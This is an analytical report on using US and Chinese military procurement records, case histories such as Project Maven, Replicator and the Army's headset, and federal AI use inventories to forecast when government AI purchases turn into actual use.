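Right-censoring also lowers the latest share, since some contracts were only weeks old when the data ended. If agencies eventually obligated 74 percent of the $91.8 billion, as they had in the first batch, they would still have about $60 billion to obligate. But the Army's headset agreement with Microsoft had reached only about 6 percent of its original ceiling. The number of the 251 empty contracts that have since received an order would show better than any new total whether a high ceiling predicts later spending. The 2026 article does not report that number.

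### Contract counts that do not add up

The 2026 article gives 489 as the total number of contracts in the 2024 study, but 657 as the number held by the Defense Department alone. The 657 is most likely a running total that includes the earlier study, which would make it 657 of the 961 contracts in the two studies combined. The Defense Department had 254 contracts in the earlier study, so it would have won 403 of the 489 new ones, or 82 percent.

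The 2026 figure of 1,319 defence contracts appears to cover only new contracts, since NASA's count fell from 115 to 71 between the two studies and a running total should not fall. The number of new Defense Department contracts more than tripled, although comparing 657 with 1,319 suggests that it only doubled.

The obligations figure may contain the same mistake. Without the 251 empty contracts, the 2024 study's total potential value, which should be the upper limit on obligations, is only about $420 million, but the study reports $675 million in obligations. If the $675 million includes the $261 million from the first study, new obligations were $414 million, just under that limit. Depending on this and on the disputed dates, yearly obligations grew by a factor of between four and twelve from the second study to the third.

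The starting figures are also uncertain. The first article reported 663 contracts and more than $1 billion in spending. The later two give 472 contracts and $261 million for the same study and don't explain the change. If the original spending figure were correct, spending would have been lower in the second period than in the first, although the second period was much shorter.

Several smaller figures in the 2026 article are also wrong or out of date. It reports a 1,605 percent rise in the potential value of Defense Department contracts, but an increase from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion is about 2,000 percent. Its breakdown of obligations by industry repeats the 2024 article's figures of $366 million for professional and technical services and $17 million for information businesses. It attributes 98 percent of spending to these two categories, but the two figures add up to only 5 percent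 of $7.2 billion.

None of this casts doubt on a large rise in AI contracting, but forecasters should treat the exact multiples as unreliable and recompute them from the contract records where possible.

### Did the series predict what happened?

The articles' predictions offer a small test of how well contract counts work as a leading indicator. In 2022 the researchers expected the market to grow and large established contractors to move in quickly. By 2026 both had happened. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms with the most contract value. But these predictions were fairly safe, because they included no numbers or dates and large contractors dominate most federal markets once the sums become large.

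The researchers also expected civilian agencies to become more willing to invest. The number of agencies with AI contracts rose from 17 to 23 and then 28, and the potential value of contracts outside the Defense Department grew from $86 million to about $1 billion. The prediction was right in absolute terms, although the civilian share of total potential value fell from 24 percent to about 1 percent.

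Larson and colleagues' 2024 prediction about specific firms was less successful. They expected RAND, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon to follow the other large contractors into the market, but none of the three is among the five leading firms that Dawson and colleagues named two years later. They may still hold smaller contracts.

Larson and colleagues' most important claim for forecasting operational use was that the government had begun to move from experimenting with AI to implementing it. They based this on the new high-ceiling contracts and on a shift from research and technical services towards information businesses, the category that includes software publishers. The potential value of contracts in that category had risen from $5 million to $2.2 billion. But agencies had obligated only $17 million of it, less than 1 percent, so almost all of the apparent shift to implementation was money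 not yet committed.

Two years later, after potential value had grown another twentyfold, Denford and colleagues concluded that the government was "still in the experimental phase of AI". They pointed out that 87 percent of suppliers had only one or two contracts and that a large share of potential value was in contracts that price each order separately. They also saw signs of maturity, such as more fixed-price contracts. In their other 2026 article, they describe a market moving from pilots to enterprise adoption but again conclude that it is still experimental.

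These conclusions conflict partly because the researchers changed the test. In 2024 they looked at the size of contract ceilings, and by that measure the government should have been far into implementation by 2026. In 2026 they counted small suppliers instead, which would mean the government had been experimenting all along. Neither test measures actual use of AI.

The series therefore predicted further purchases reasonably well, but it could not show whether agencies had started to use what they bought. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) similarly consider procurement records in general better at showing formal adoption than daily use. Agencies' own inventories of AI uses are a more direct check of actual use, at least outside defence.

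### What the Chinese military's award notices show

China publishes no full equivalent of the American contract records, but its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), posts some unclassified tenders and the names of the winners. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. China's military budget is probably several hundred billion dollars a year, so the visible AI contracts are a tiny part of it.

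The researchers first used keywords to find notices that might concern AI. They then classified these notices in two ways, by searching the titles for a longer list of keywords and by having a language model check each notice against a written definition. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided. The longer list included words as general as "data", "software" and "server", so the result depended heavily on the model and the human reviewers.

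The definition was also broad. It covered hardware that might carry AI and any collection or processing of data, so a purchase of servers could count even if the unit never ran AI on them. The Chinese count is therefore broader than the American counts based on finding "AI" in a description, and comparing 2,857 Chinese notices with 1,743 American contracts would be meaningless.

The PLA published 1,039 AI-related notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a modest rise of 20 percent (McFaul and colleagues give 16). The total value of the notices rose by 12.5 percent, so the average notice was worth slightly less. They warn that they cannot draw firm conclusions about the trend because a batch of notices from early 2023 is missing, but they later say that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI buying. A 20 percent rise is weak support for that claim, and it could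 also come from a change in how many contracts the PLA chose to publish.

The notices are more useful for identifying suppliers, although the leading suppliers differ by number of contracts and by total value. Among the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were firms that did not report any state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions. An earlier CSET study, from 2021, also found that most suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA were private firms, many of them young. State-owned firms received more money, however, with $242.9 million against $100.8 million for the other firms. The larger contracts still went mostly to state-owned firms, so the counts alone could wrongly suggest that private firms had displaced the old defence companies.

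Successful Chinese firms can also be harder to track, because a company that completes a public contract may get further work through invitation-only or other non-public contracts. A supplier that disappears from the public notices may therefore have failed or become trusted enough for secret work. The American studies of small-business awards measured progress by looking for later contracts, but the same search in China would probably miss many of the most successful firms.

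### What a request for proposals reveals

The PLA's requests for proposals describe what it wants to buy and are often more informative than the award notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict how political events would develop, tools to make and detect deepfakes, and ways to find American ships and submarines.

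American contract descriptions rarely give this much detail. The PLA probably does because it wants offers from commercial firms that have never worked with the military and would not otherwise know what to propose. A request is good evidence that some office has a particular use in mind and is willing to pay for work on it. Several requests for the same function from different units would be stronger evidence, since a single request may reflect only one officer's interest.

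Most of the requests had small budgets and allowed only three to six months for the work, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. A forecaster might therefore expect a prototype within a year of the request, but should not expect a product in general use.

A tender suggests that the PLA unit issuing it does not yet have the capability in the form it wants. The PLA may also cancel the tender or find the result disappointing. Award notices are also weak evidence of deployment, and many of their titles point to development work. For example, Northwestern Polytechnical University won a contract worth almost $700,000 for the "Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". The title does not show what the algorithm does or who would use it.

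There is no known base rate for how often Chinese military requests lead to contracts, or how often those contracts lead to operational use. The ratio of the 2,857 awards to the 9,000 requests, about a third, is not a reliable estimate of the first rate because the studies selected their documents separately and did not match each request to an award. One of the studies also lacks a batch of notices from early 2023, and some awards may have gone unpublished.

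### Tenders that name DeepSeek

Searching for one product avoids many of the problems with broad keyword lists. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, looked for tenders that named DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models are partly open for others to download and adapt. On the PLA's procurement platform, they found dozens of documents from about six months of 2025 that specified tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts.

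DeepSeek documents make up a small share of the PLA's procurement notices. The platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, or about three million in six months if it posts only on working days. Even 100 DeepSeek documents would be about one in 30,000. They show that several parts of the military wanted the models, but they don't measure how widely soldiers use them.

Hardware contracts may be as informative as contracts that name a model. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm that builds computers around Huawei's processors and AI chips. It also has AI hardware contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi with the PLA and other defence bodies. A unit that buys these computers can run models from DeepSeek or a rival on them without naming the model in a tender.

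The first report of the PLA using DeepSeek came before most of the purchases that Cheung and Lau studied. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relayed a newspaper report from 23 March 2025 that the PLA had begun using the model for a range of non-combat tasks. Cheung and Lau's six months of documents began at about that time or a little later. Earlier tenders may exist, but a unit can download an open model and try it on computers it already owns. A procurement search would then find nothing until the unit wanted something larger or better supported. For open models, tenders may therefore come after the first use and be a leading indicator only of wider use.

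Most of Cheung and Lau's evidence of use comes from outside the tenders. A senior engineer at an aircraft design institute, who had worked on Chinese fighter jets, said publicly that his team used DeepSeek in its research. Police forces were testing it for video surveillance and decisions in the field, but most of these projects were still pilots, and officers mainly used the software to draft documents. A forecaster who relied on the stated purpose of a police project would have expected a much more ambitious use of the software.

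Chinese military researchers also disagreed about the models. Some thought DeepSeek could help commanders react faster to electronic attacks. Others reported that a smaller version sometimes gave unstable or overly aggressive advice on choosing targets, and that the larger one needed too much computing power for small drones. Cheung and Lau conclude that adoption was still "nascent". These technical doubts are a reason to think tenders for office software are more likely to lead to actual use than tenders for weapons control, even when both name the same model.

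### Notices that disappear

Every count of Chinese contracts depends on which documents the authorities publish and how long they leave them online. These counts omit secret contracts, which probably include many of the purchases closest to combat. Public requests are partly meant to attract new commercial suppliers, so a sample of them will overrepresent small experiments and private firms.

Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are no longer accessible online, and they do not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive. Outsiders therefore cannot check the translations, nor can they re-sort the requests using a narrower definition of AI, as they can with American contracts. They also cannot tell whether the authorities removed the most sensitive requests before the researchers copied the rest. If so, the sample makes the PLA's plans look tamer than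 they are.

Changes in access can also look like changes in buying. Because notices from early 2023 are missing, a simple chart would show a boom that May. Reduced access could have the opposite effect. If the PLA published 150 AI notices a month and then moved half of them to a restricted site, the public count would fall to 75, and a forecaster might mistake the military's increased secrecy for a loss of interest in AI.

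A forecaster can guard against this by saving each notice on the day it appears and recording the total number of notices on the platform. If AI notices fall by half and all other notices do too, the likely cause is restricted access. If only AI notices fall, the PLA may be buying less AI or hiding more of its AI purchases, and a forecaster would need evidence beyond the notices to tell which.

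## Six histories from first award to use or failure

Contract counts cover a whole field but don't show whether a particular product reached its users, so this section follows six well-known American cases. In the fastest, the military was using a commercial product months before outsiders could learn of the deal. In the two slowest, an uncrewed combat aircraft and an augmented-reality headset had not entered regular use about seven years after their makers' first awards. Three of the six lost a major supplier, but the military still kept the capability in two of those cases.

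These cases can show how an award leads to use, or why it doesn't, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Products become famous because they help in a war, waste a great deal of money or end up in court, while an award that leads to nothing attracts little attention. Suppose that 100 of 500 funded products reach users, and that journalists write about 20 of these successes and five of the 400 failures. The success rate among the 25 famous products would be 80 percent, four times the true rate. A forecaster who wants to estimate the odds needs complete lists of awards, such as those behind DIU's published rates. But a single case can disprove a rule, such as the rule that use always comes after a contract.

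Each history starts with the first public award or announcement and what an observer could have inferred from it. It then follows the product to its first documented use and its latest known status.

### Keyhole

In February 2003, In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million in Keyhole, a California start-up, according to Institutional Investor's *The Intelligence Investor*. Keyhole's software let users fly over a three-dimensional model of the earth built from satellite and aerial photographs. The investment was In-Q-Tel's first on behalf of the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which supplied maps and image analysis to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

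In-Q-Tel did not announce the investment until 25 June, so an observer could not have inferred anything from it before then. But television networks used Keyhole's product to show viewers Iraqi cities during the war, and Keyhole also sold to property and insurance firms. Anyone who saw the product on the news could have guessed that the Pentagon would want it too.

The Pentagon was already using Keyhole's software when In-Q-Tel announced the investment. In the announcement (In-Q-Tel, 2003), Rob Zitz, a NIMA director, said the agency had put the software to work at the Pentagon "within two weeks of In-Q-Tel's engagement with Keyhole". If the engagement began with the investment, NIMA was using the software by the middle of March, 15 to 19 weeks before the announcement. A forecaster relying on the announcement would therefore have had a negative lead time.

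The whole process probably took longer than two weeks. NIMA had become an In-Q-Tel partner in the summer of 2002, so the search for such a product may have lasted months. In-Q-Tel's *Our Milestones* counts the two weeks from when NIMA adopted the technology, which would leave out any time the agency spent deciding. The evidence of use comes only from one official's statement, which Route Fifty's *In-Q-Tel investment proves its worth in Iraq* (2003) repeated that week.

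Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and turned its software into Google Earth, so Keyhole was no longer a separate supplier. According to Institutional Investor, In-Q-Tel's money was last-minute financing, and commanders would have had a less accurate picture of the war without it. If so, the product's later use was partly a treatment effect, because the investment helped keep the product available as well as identifying it.

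### Project Maven

Project Maven began with an order rather than a contract. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to apply AI to drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. The order was more informative than most purchases because it named a task and had a senior sponsor. By July, officials were promising to have algorithms in a war zone by the end of the year.

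As promised, analysts supporting the campaign against Islamic State were using the first algorithms to pick out objects in drone video in December 2017, less than eight months after the order. Contract records were a poor guide to who had built the algorithms. Google supplied the project as a subcontractor, and its role became widely known only through press reports in March 2018. After staff protests, Google announced that June that it would not renew the work. The project continued with other firms.

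The name later covered a much broader product. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources for commanders and helps them choose targets faster. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The department raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025.

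The number of users then grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a senior official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The official linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the system had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

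Maven's lead time therefore depends on which outcome is measured. The original order came less than eight months before an algorithm was first used, but more than nine years before the system had 100,000 users. The 2024 contract came more than six years after first use, but gave 28 months' warning of very wide use.

The project took much longer to become a program of record, with a permanent budget line, than to reach first use. A forecaster who waited for that status before predicting use would have been years late. In October 2022 an official blamed Congress for holding up the project's transfer to new owners (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The part that went to NIMA's successor, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, became a program of record in 2023. The Smart System still wasn't one in March 2026, when the deputy secretary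 ordered the change by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Eight days before that deadline, Harper still described the change as ordered rather than completed.

By late 2026 Maven was spreading further and displacing older tools. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" others (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and in November the Coast Guard included Maven in its modernisation plans (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

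### Anduril

Anduril, a defence company founded in 2017, won a small open-topic SBIR award from the Air Force in 2019. Howell and colleagues found that such awards helped new firms on average, but this one was of very little use for predicting whether Anduril would win more contracts. Border officials had been testing Anduril's surveillance towers since 2018, the Marine Corps had hired it to help guard bases, and private investors valued it at more than $1 billion in 2019. Anyone who knew this would have expected more contracts even without the award.

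The 2019 award also gave no indication that Anduril would move into combat aircraft. The company's first product to reach regular use was the surveillance tower, which the border agency made a program of record in 2020. Anduril got its uncrewed combat jet, Fury, in 2023 by buying Blue Force Technologies, which had designed it. A study that matched awards to later contracts by firm would credit the 2019 award with a jet that Anduril acquired four years later.

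A better signal came in April 2024, when the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build prototypes of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. This decision identified a specific product, a buyer and a planned purchase. Anduril's Fury first flew in October 2025. In June 2026 the Air Force gave both companies contracts for final development and production, 26 months after choosing them and months ahead of schedule, according to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*.

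The first Fury built at Anduril's Ohio factory had left the production line by the end of July, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*. Anduril says the line can deliver up to 150 aircraft a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*, but the Air Force may order far fewer.

Fury has not yet reached operational use. By September 2026 it had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but Anduril was still working towards demonstrating real teamwork between crewed and uncrewed aircraft (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). More than seven years have passed since the SBIR award, and more than two and a half since the Air Force chose the aircraft. The case is right-censored, so it does not count as a failure.

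The Air Force is also buying the aircraft and the software that will control their missions under separate contracts. Three other firms were still competing to supply the software when the Air Force awarded the production contracts, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*. Fury could therefore enter service with another company's AI controlling its missions.

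### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The initiative, called Replicator, was meant mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. It gave forecasters a public target with both a quantity and a deadline, which is rare.

The announcement came without new money. *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* (Albon, 2024) reports that Congress's March 2024 spending bill included $200 million, far less than Hicks had predicted that month. The gap was a warning but not proof of trouble, because the department may have planned to find the rest of the money elsewhere in its budget.

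Hicks said in May 2024 that troops had begun to receive systems, only nine months after her announcement. One early choice was the Switchblade 600, an attack drone already in production. Albon (2024) reported in *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* that by August the Pentagon had awarded contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts, with more than 50 major subcontracts. The number of contracts was no guide to how many drones the factories would deliver, though a forecaster who relied on it would have thought the initiative was on course.

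Replicator delivered too few drones by its August 2025 deadline. The Pentagon kept detailed numbers secret, but press reports after the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds. The initiative's focus had also widened. *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon’s Replicator buying push* (Albon, 2024) reports that in September 2024 the Pentagon turned the next round to defence against small drones, and planned to request money for it in the 2026 budget. In January 2025, with Hicks about to leave office, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported doubts about what would follow.

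In November 2026 the department announced that a different office, that of its manager for unmanned systems, had spent about $782 million that year on more than 25,000 systems for Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East (Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026)). More than 24,000 of the systems were for defence against drones. Only about 1,300 attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, roughly 6 percent of the total, resemble what Hicks had promised for 2025. The announcement covered only one command and did not mention Replicator, so it does not show that Replicator met its target a year late.

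Replicator's lead time to a first delivery was nine months, but it did not deliver in the thousands within the promised two years. The wider effort has become more permanent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and the department plans to open it by October 2027.

### The Army's augmented-reality headset

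In November 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a prototype agreement worth about $480 million, roughly a hundred times the average DIU award. Microsoft was to turn its HoloLens augmented-reality headset into the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, which would overlay maps, night vision and the positions of comrades on a soldier's view. An observer had good reason for optimism, since the supplier was rich, the headset was already on sale and the Army was spending heavily.

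The Army signed the production agreement in March 2021, before it knew whether soldiers would accept the headset. The agreement's ceiling of $21.9 billion over ten years made it look like an even stronger signal. In April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the money could be wasted if soldiers did not accept the headset. In a field test that year, soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress then turned down a request for $400 million to buy more headsets and provided $40 million to develop a better version.

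By April 2025 the Army had obligated little of that money. It used the headsets in tests and training, but there is no public record of regular use in operations on any scale. Anduril took over the work from Microsoft in early 2025. That September, almost seven years after the first agreement, the Army gave Anduril and a smaller firm, Rivet, new prototype contracts for a successor.

Keyhole had also started from a product on general sale, so commercial origins alone do not explain the difference in speed. NIMA could use Keyhole's software largely as it was, while the Army needed extensive changes to HoloLens, including new sensors and a design that soldiers could wear for hours in the rain and the dark. It therefore helps forecasters to estimate how much a product must change before its new users can rely on it.

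### General-purpose AI models

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security work (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, which press accounts often give as the value of Anthropic's contract.

The agreements came too late to signal the first use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Palantir and Amazon began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, and in June 2025 Anthropic said that agencies working with classified information were already using a special version. A search of contract records for Anthropic's name could easily have missed this earlier use.

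For the other suppliers, the wait depended largely on security approval. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal that opened to staff in December 2025, five months after the agreements. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026, over 13 months after the agreements (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT, but months of security testing came before the launch (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). In June, OpenAI still expected to start in early July (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), so even a forecast based on the supplier's own date, made only a few weeks ahead, would have been about eight weeks too early.

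By then Anthropic was losing its place as a supplier to the department. It had kept contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to agree. It refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), in which Bot Mutiny, a minor site, summarizes the later court opinion.

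Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On 13 October it asked for a rehearing. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

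Meanwhile the department replaced Claude. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 180 days ran out on 2 September, but nine days later officials were still planning to finish moving classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after the deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). The delay suggests that Claude had become part of the department's real work, since the department could have dropped an unused tool quickly.

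An observer in July 2025 could not have found this risk in the contract records, which show amounts and dates but rarely the terms of use. But Anthropic's restrictions were public, and the January directive on contract wording, issued about two months before the removal order, was a clear warning.

### Lead times by type of technology

The table compares the six cases, with separate rows for two AI models. Some dates mark delivery or access because nobody recorded when regular use began.

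| Product | First public sign | First documented use, delivery or access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyhole, commercial software | Announcement, June 2003 | In use by about mid-March 2003 | Use came 15 to 19 weeks before the sign |
| Gemini, commercial AI model | Agreement, July 2025 | On GenAI.mil, December 2025 | 5 months |
| ChatGPT, commercial AI model | Agreement, July 2025 | On GenAI.mil, August 2026 | 13 months |
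| Project Maven, image-recognition software | Order, April 2017 | In use, December 2017 | Under 8 months |
| Replicator, small drones | Announcement, August 2023 | First deliveries, May 2024 | 9 months; thousands took over 2 years |
| Army headset | Prototype agreement, November 2018 | No regular use documented | New prototypes after almost 7 years |
| Fury, uncrewed combat jet | Air Force selection, April 2024 | None yet | Over 2½ years so far |

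Software reached users within about a year in every case here, and commercial software sometimes reached them before there was any public sign of it. It can run on computers the government already owns, so the main delay is getting permission to put it on a network. As with DeepSeek in China, an award for such a product is better evidence that its use will spread than that its use will begin.

New hardware takes years because engineers must design and test it, a factory must make it, and Congress must usually fund the purchase in a yearly budget. This gives forecasters much more warning, but it also gives the project more time to fail. Replicator's first drones arrived quickly because a factory was already making some of them, and the delay came in reaching large numbers. A forecast about hardware should therefore state a quantity. The forecast "The Pentagon will field Replicator drones by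 August 2025" would have been correct even though the Pentagon had not fielded thousands by then.

The Army agreed to a huge contract ceiling for a headset that soldiers had not yet accepted, and it spent little of that amount. The Pentagon raised Maven's ceiling when commands were already using the system, and the number of users doubled the next year. A raised ceiling on a product in use therefore seems to deserve more weight than a large ceiling on a new product, but the evidence is only two cases, and the Iran campaign caused at least part of Maven's growth.

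War also mattered for Keyhole, and a forecaster could not have predicted from procurement records when the war would start. A sudden military need can turn a product with a few users into a standard tool within months. The effect is greatest when the product already works and an office already has access to it, as with both Keyhole and Maven.

Official dates were only sometimes reliable. Maven's team met its deadline, and the Air Force awarded its aircraft contracts early. ChatGPT's arrival and Claude's removal were weeks late, and Replicator missed its date by far more.

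### Forecasting a vendor or a capability

A forecast can be about one vendor's product or about a capability that any supplier might provide. In July 2025, a forecaster might have predicted that the Pentagon would be using Claude at the end of 2026, or that it would be using some general-purpose AI model. Because of events in 2026, only the second prediction was right.

Suppose the forecaster had given each of the four suppliers a 75 percent chance of having its model in regular use. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that all four would succeed was 32 percent, and the chance that at least one would was over 99 percent. The second figure is too high because the suppliers shared some risks. A security scandal or a change of policy could have kept every such model off the networks. If the forecaster put the chance of such a ban at 10 percent, and gave each supplier an 83 percent chance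 otherwise, each would still have about a 75 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one model would be in use would fall to 90 percent. Predicting that the capability will be in use is still much safer than predicting that a particular supplier will succeed, but only to the extent that the suppliers' risks differ.

Anduril replaced Microsoft on the headset program, but soldiers still had no headset they could use every day, because the main obstacle was the technology. With Maven, the obstacle was Google's unwillingness to take part, and other suppliers could take over the work. A forecaster who sees a vendor in trouble should therefore ask whether a rival would face the same trouble.

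The two forecasts also need different evidence. Whether the Navy will use Saltmarsh's boat-detection software depends partly on the company's finances, terms of use and relations with officials. For forecasting whether the Navy will use any AI to detect boats, several agreements with different firms for that task are better evidence than a large award to one of them, and so is a budget line that names the task but no supplier.

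A vendor forecast should also specify how it will be scored if the company is sold. Google Earth grew out of Keyhole's software, and Fury had another owner before Anduril. If a large contractor buys Saltmarsh and the Navy uses the detector under a new name, a forecast about Saltmarsh could count as either right or wrong unless the forecaster set a rule at the start. The sale would not affect a capability forecast.

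## Comparing purchases with observed use

In the six histories, the evidence of use came mostly from officials and reporters. American civilian agencies publish yearly lists of their own AI uses, which are a more systematic source. These lists suggest that a forecaster who follows only contracts will miss many uses. Among deployed uses whose origin is known, agencies built more than a quarter without a contractor and got some of the others free or inside software they already had. Military and intelligence agencies do not have to publish such lists, so for most security uses, nobody outside government can measure how much the spending records omit.

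### The federal inventories

Executive Order 13960 first directed agencies to list their AI uses in December 2020, and Congress made this a legal requirement two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the instructions for these lists. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls for a separate entry for most uses, with the use's purpose, stage, supplier and the date it became operational or its pilot began.

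That date is the best public evidence of when use started. But OMB counts a use as operational if it is "actively authorized or utilized", so the date may show only when the agency approved the software.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* sorted the 3,611 entries for 2025 by stage.

| Stage | Meaning | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | In development or being acquired | 1,479 | 41% |
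| Pilot | In a limited test | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | Authorised or in use | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | Listed the year before, since discontinued | 314 | 9% |
| None of these labels | Unclear | 338 | 9% |

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted, but that figure equals the sum of those two stages and the 338 unclear entries. Even if all 338 were deployed, only 38 percent of the inventory would be in operation. A headline about 3,600 government uses of AI therefore overstates operational use by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5.

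Reports also differ on how much the number of AI use cases has grown since 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth at 105 percent, but compares the new total with an early 2024 count of 1,757. FedScoop gives a final 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the growth 69 percent.

NASA accounts for a good part of even that increase. It listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that a NASA spokeswoman attributed the rise to fuller reporting of research projects, with no major change in actual use. Without NASA, the total grew by 51 percent. Some of the remaining growth may also come from reporting, since the Energy Department's list more than quadrupled in the same year and had risen and fallen before as officials reinterpreted the rule on research.

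In December 2023, GAO found that 15 of 20 agency AI inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that some agencies had listed general statistical software such as Stata as an AI use, while others had not. An agency's absence from the inventories is also weak evidence that it doesn't use AI. The Small Business Administration, which oversees SBIR, published its first inventory only in March 2026, and its officials could not explain to GAO why it had taken so long. That September, its inspector general still wanted it to classify its riskier uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

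### What agencies may leave out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, as well as most basic and applied research. They may also withhold an entry from the public if the law allows, though AI Analytics found only 24 such entries.

Because of these exemptions, the inventories and the contract counts hardly overlap. The Defense Department accounts for almost all of the potential contract value in the latest count by Denford and colleagues, but none of its uses are in the inventory. If the Navy adopted Saltmarsh's boat-detection software, the inventory would not show it, but if the Coast Guard adopted it, the software should appear in the Department of Homeland Security's list unless it was part of a national security system.

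Brookings found that 170 of the Justice Department's AI inventory entries and 86 of Homeland Security's support law enforcement. The inventories are therefore more useful for forecasting police and border technology than for forecasting military AI.

Agencies' AI use inventories are less useful for tracking chatbot use. OMB lets an agency report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents, writing code and managing computer security. An agency can make the same entry whether 50 or 50,000 people there draft letters with AI.

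### Matching uses to contracts

Nobody appears to have published a full match between the inventories and contract records. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, wrote that the 2024 inventory had been expanded to link uses to contracts and solicitations. The 2025 guidance has a field for the supplier's name but not for a contract number.

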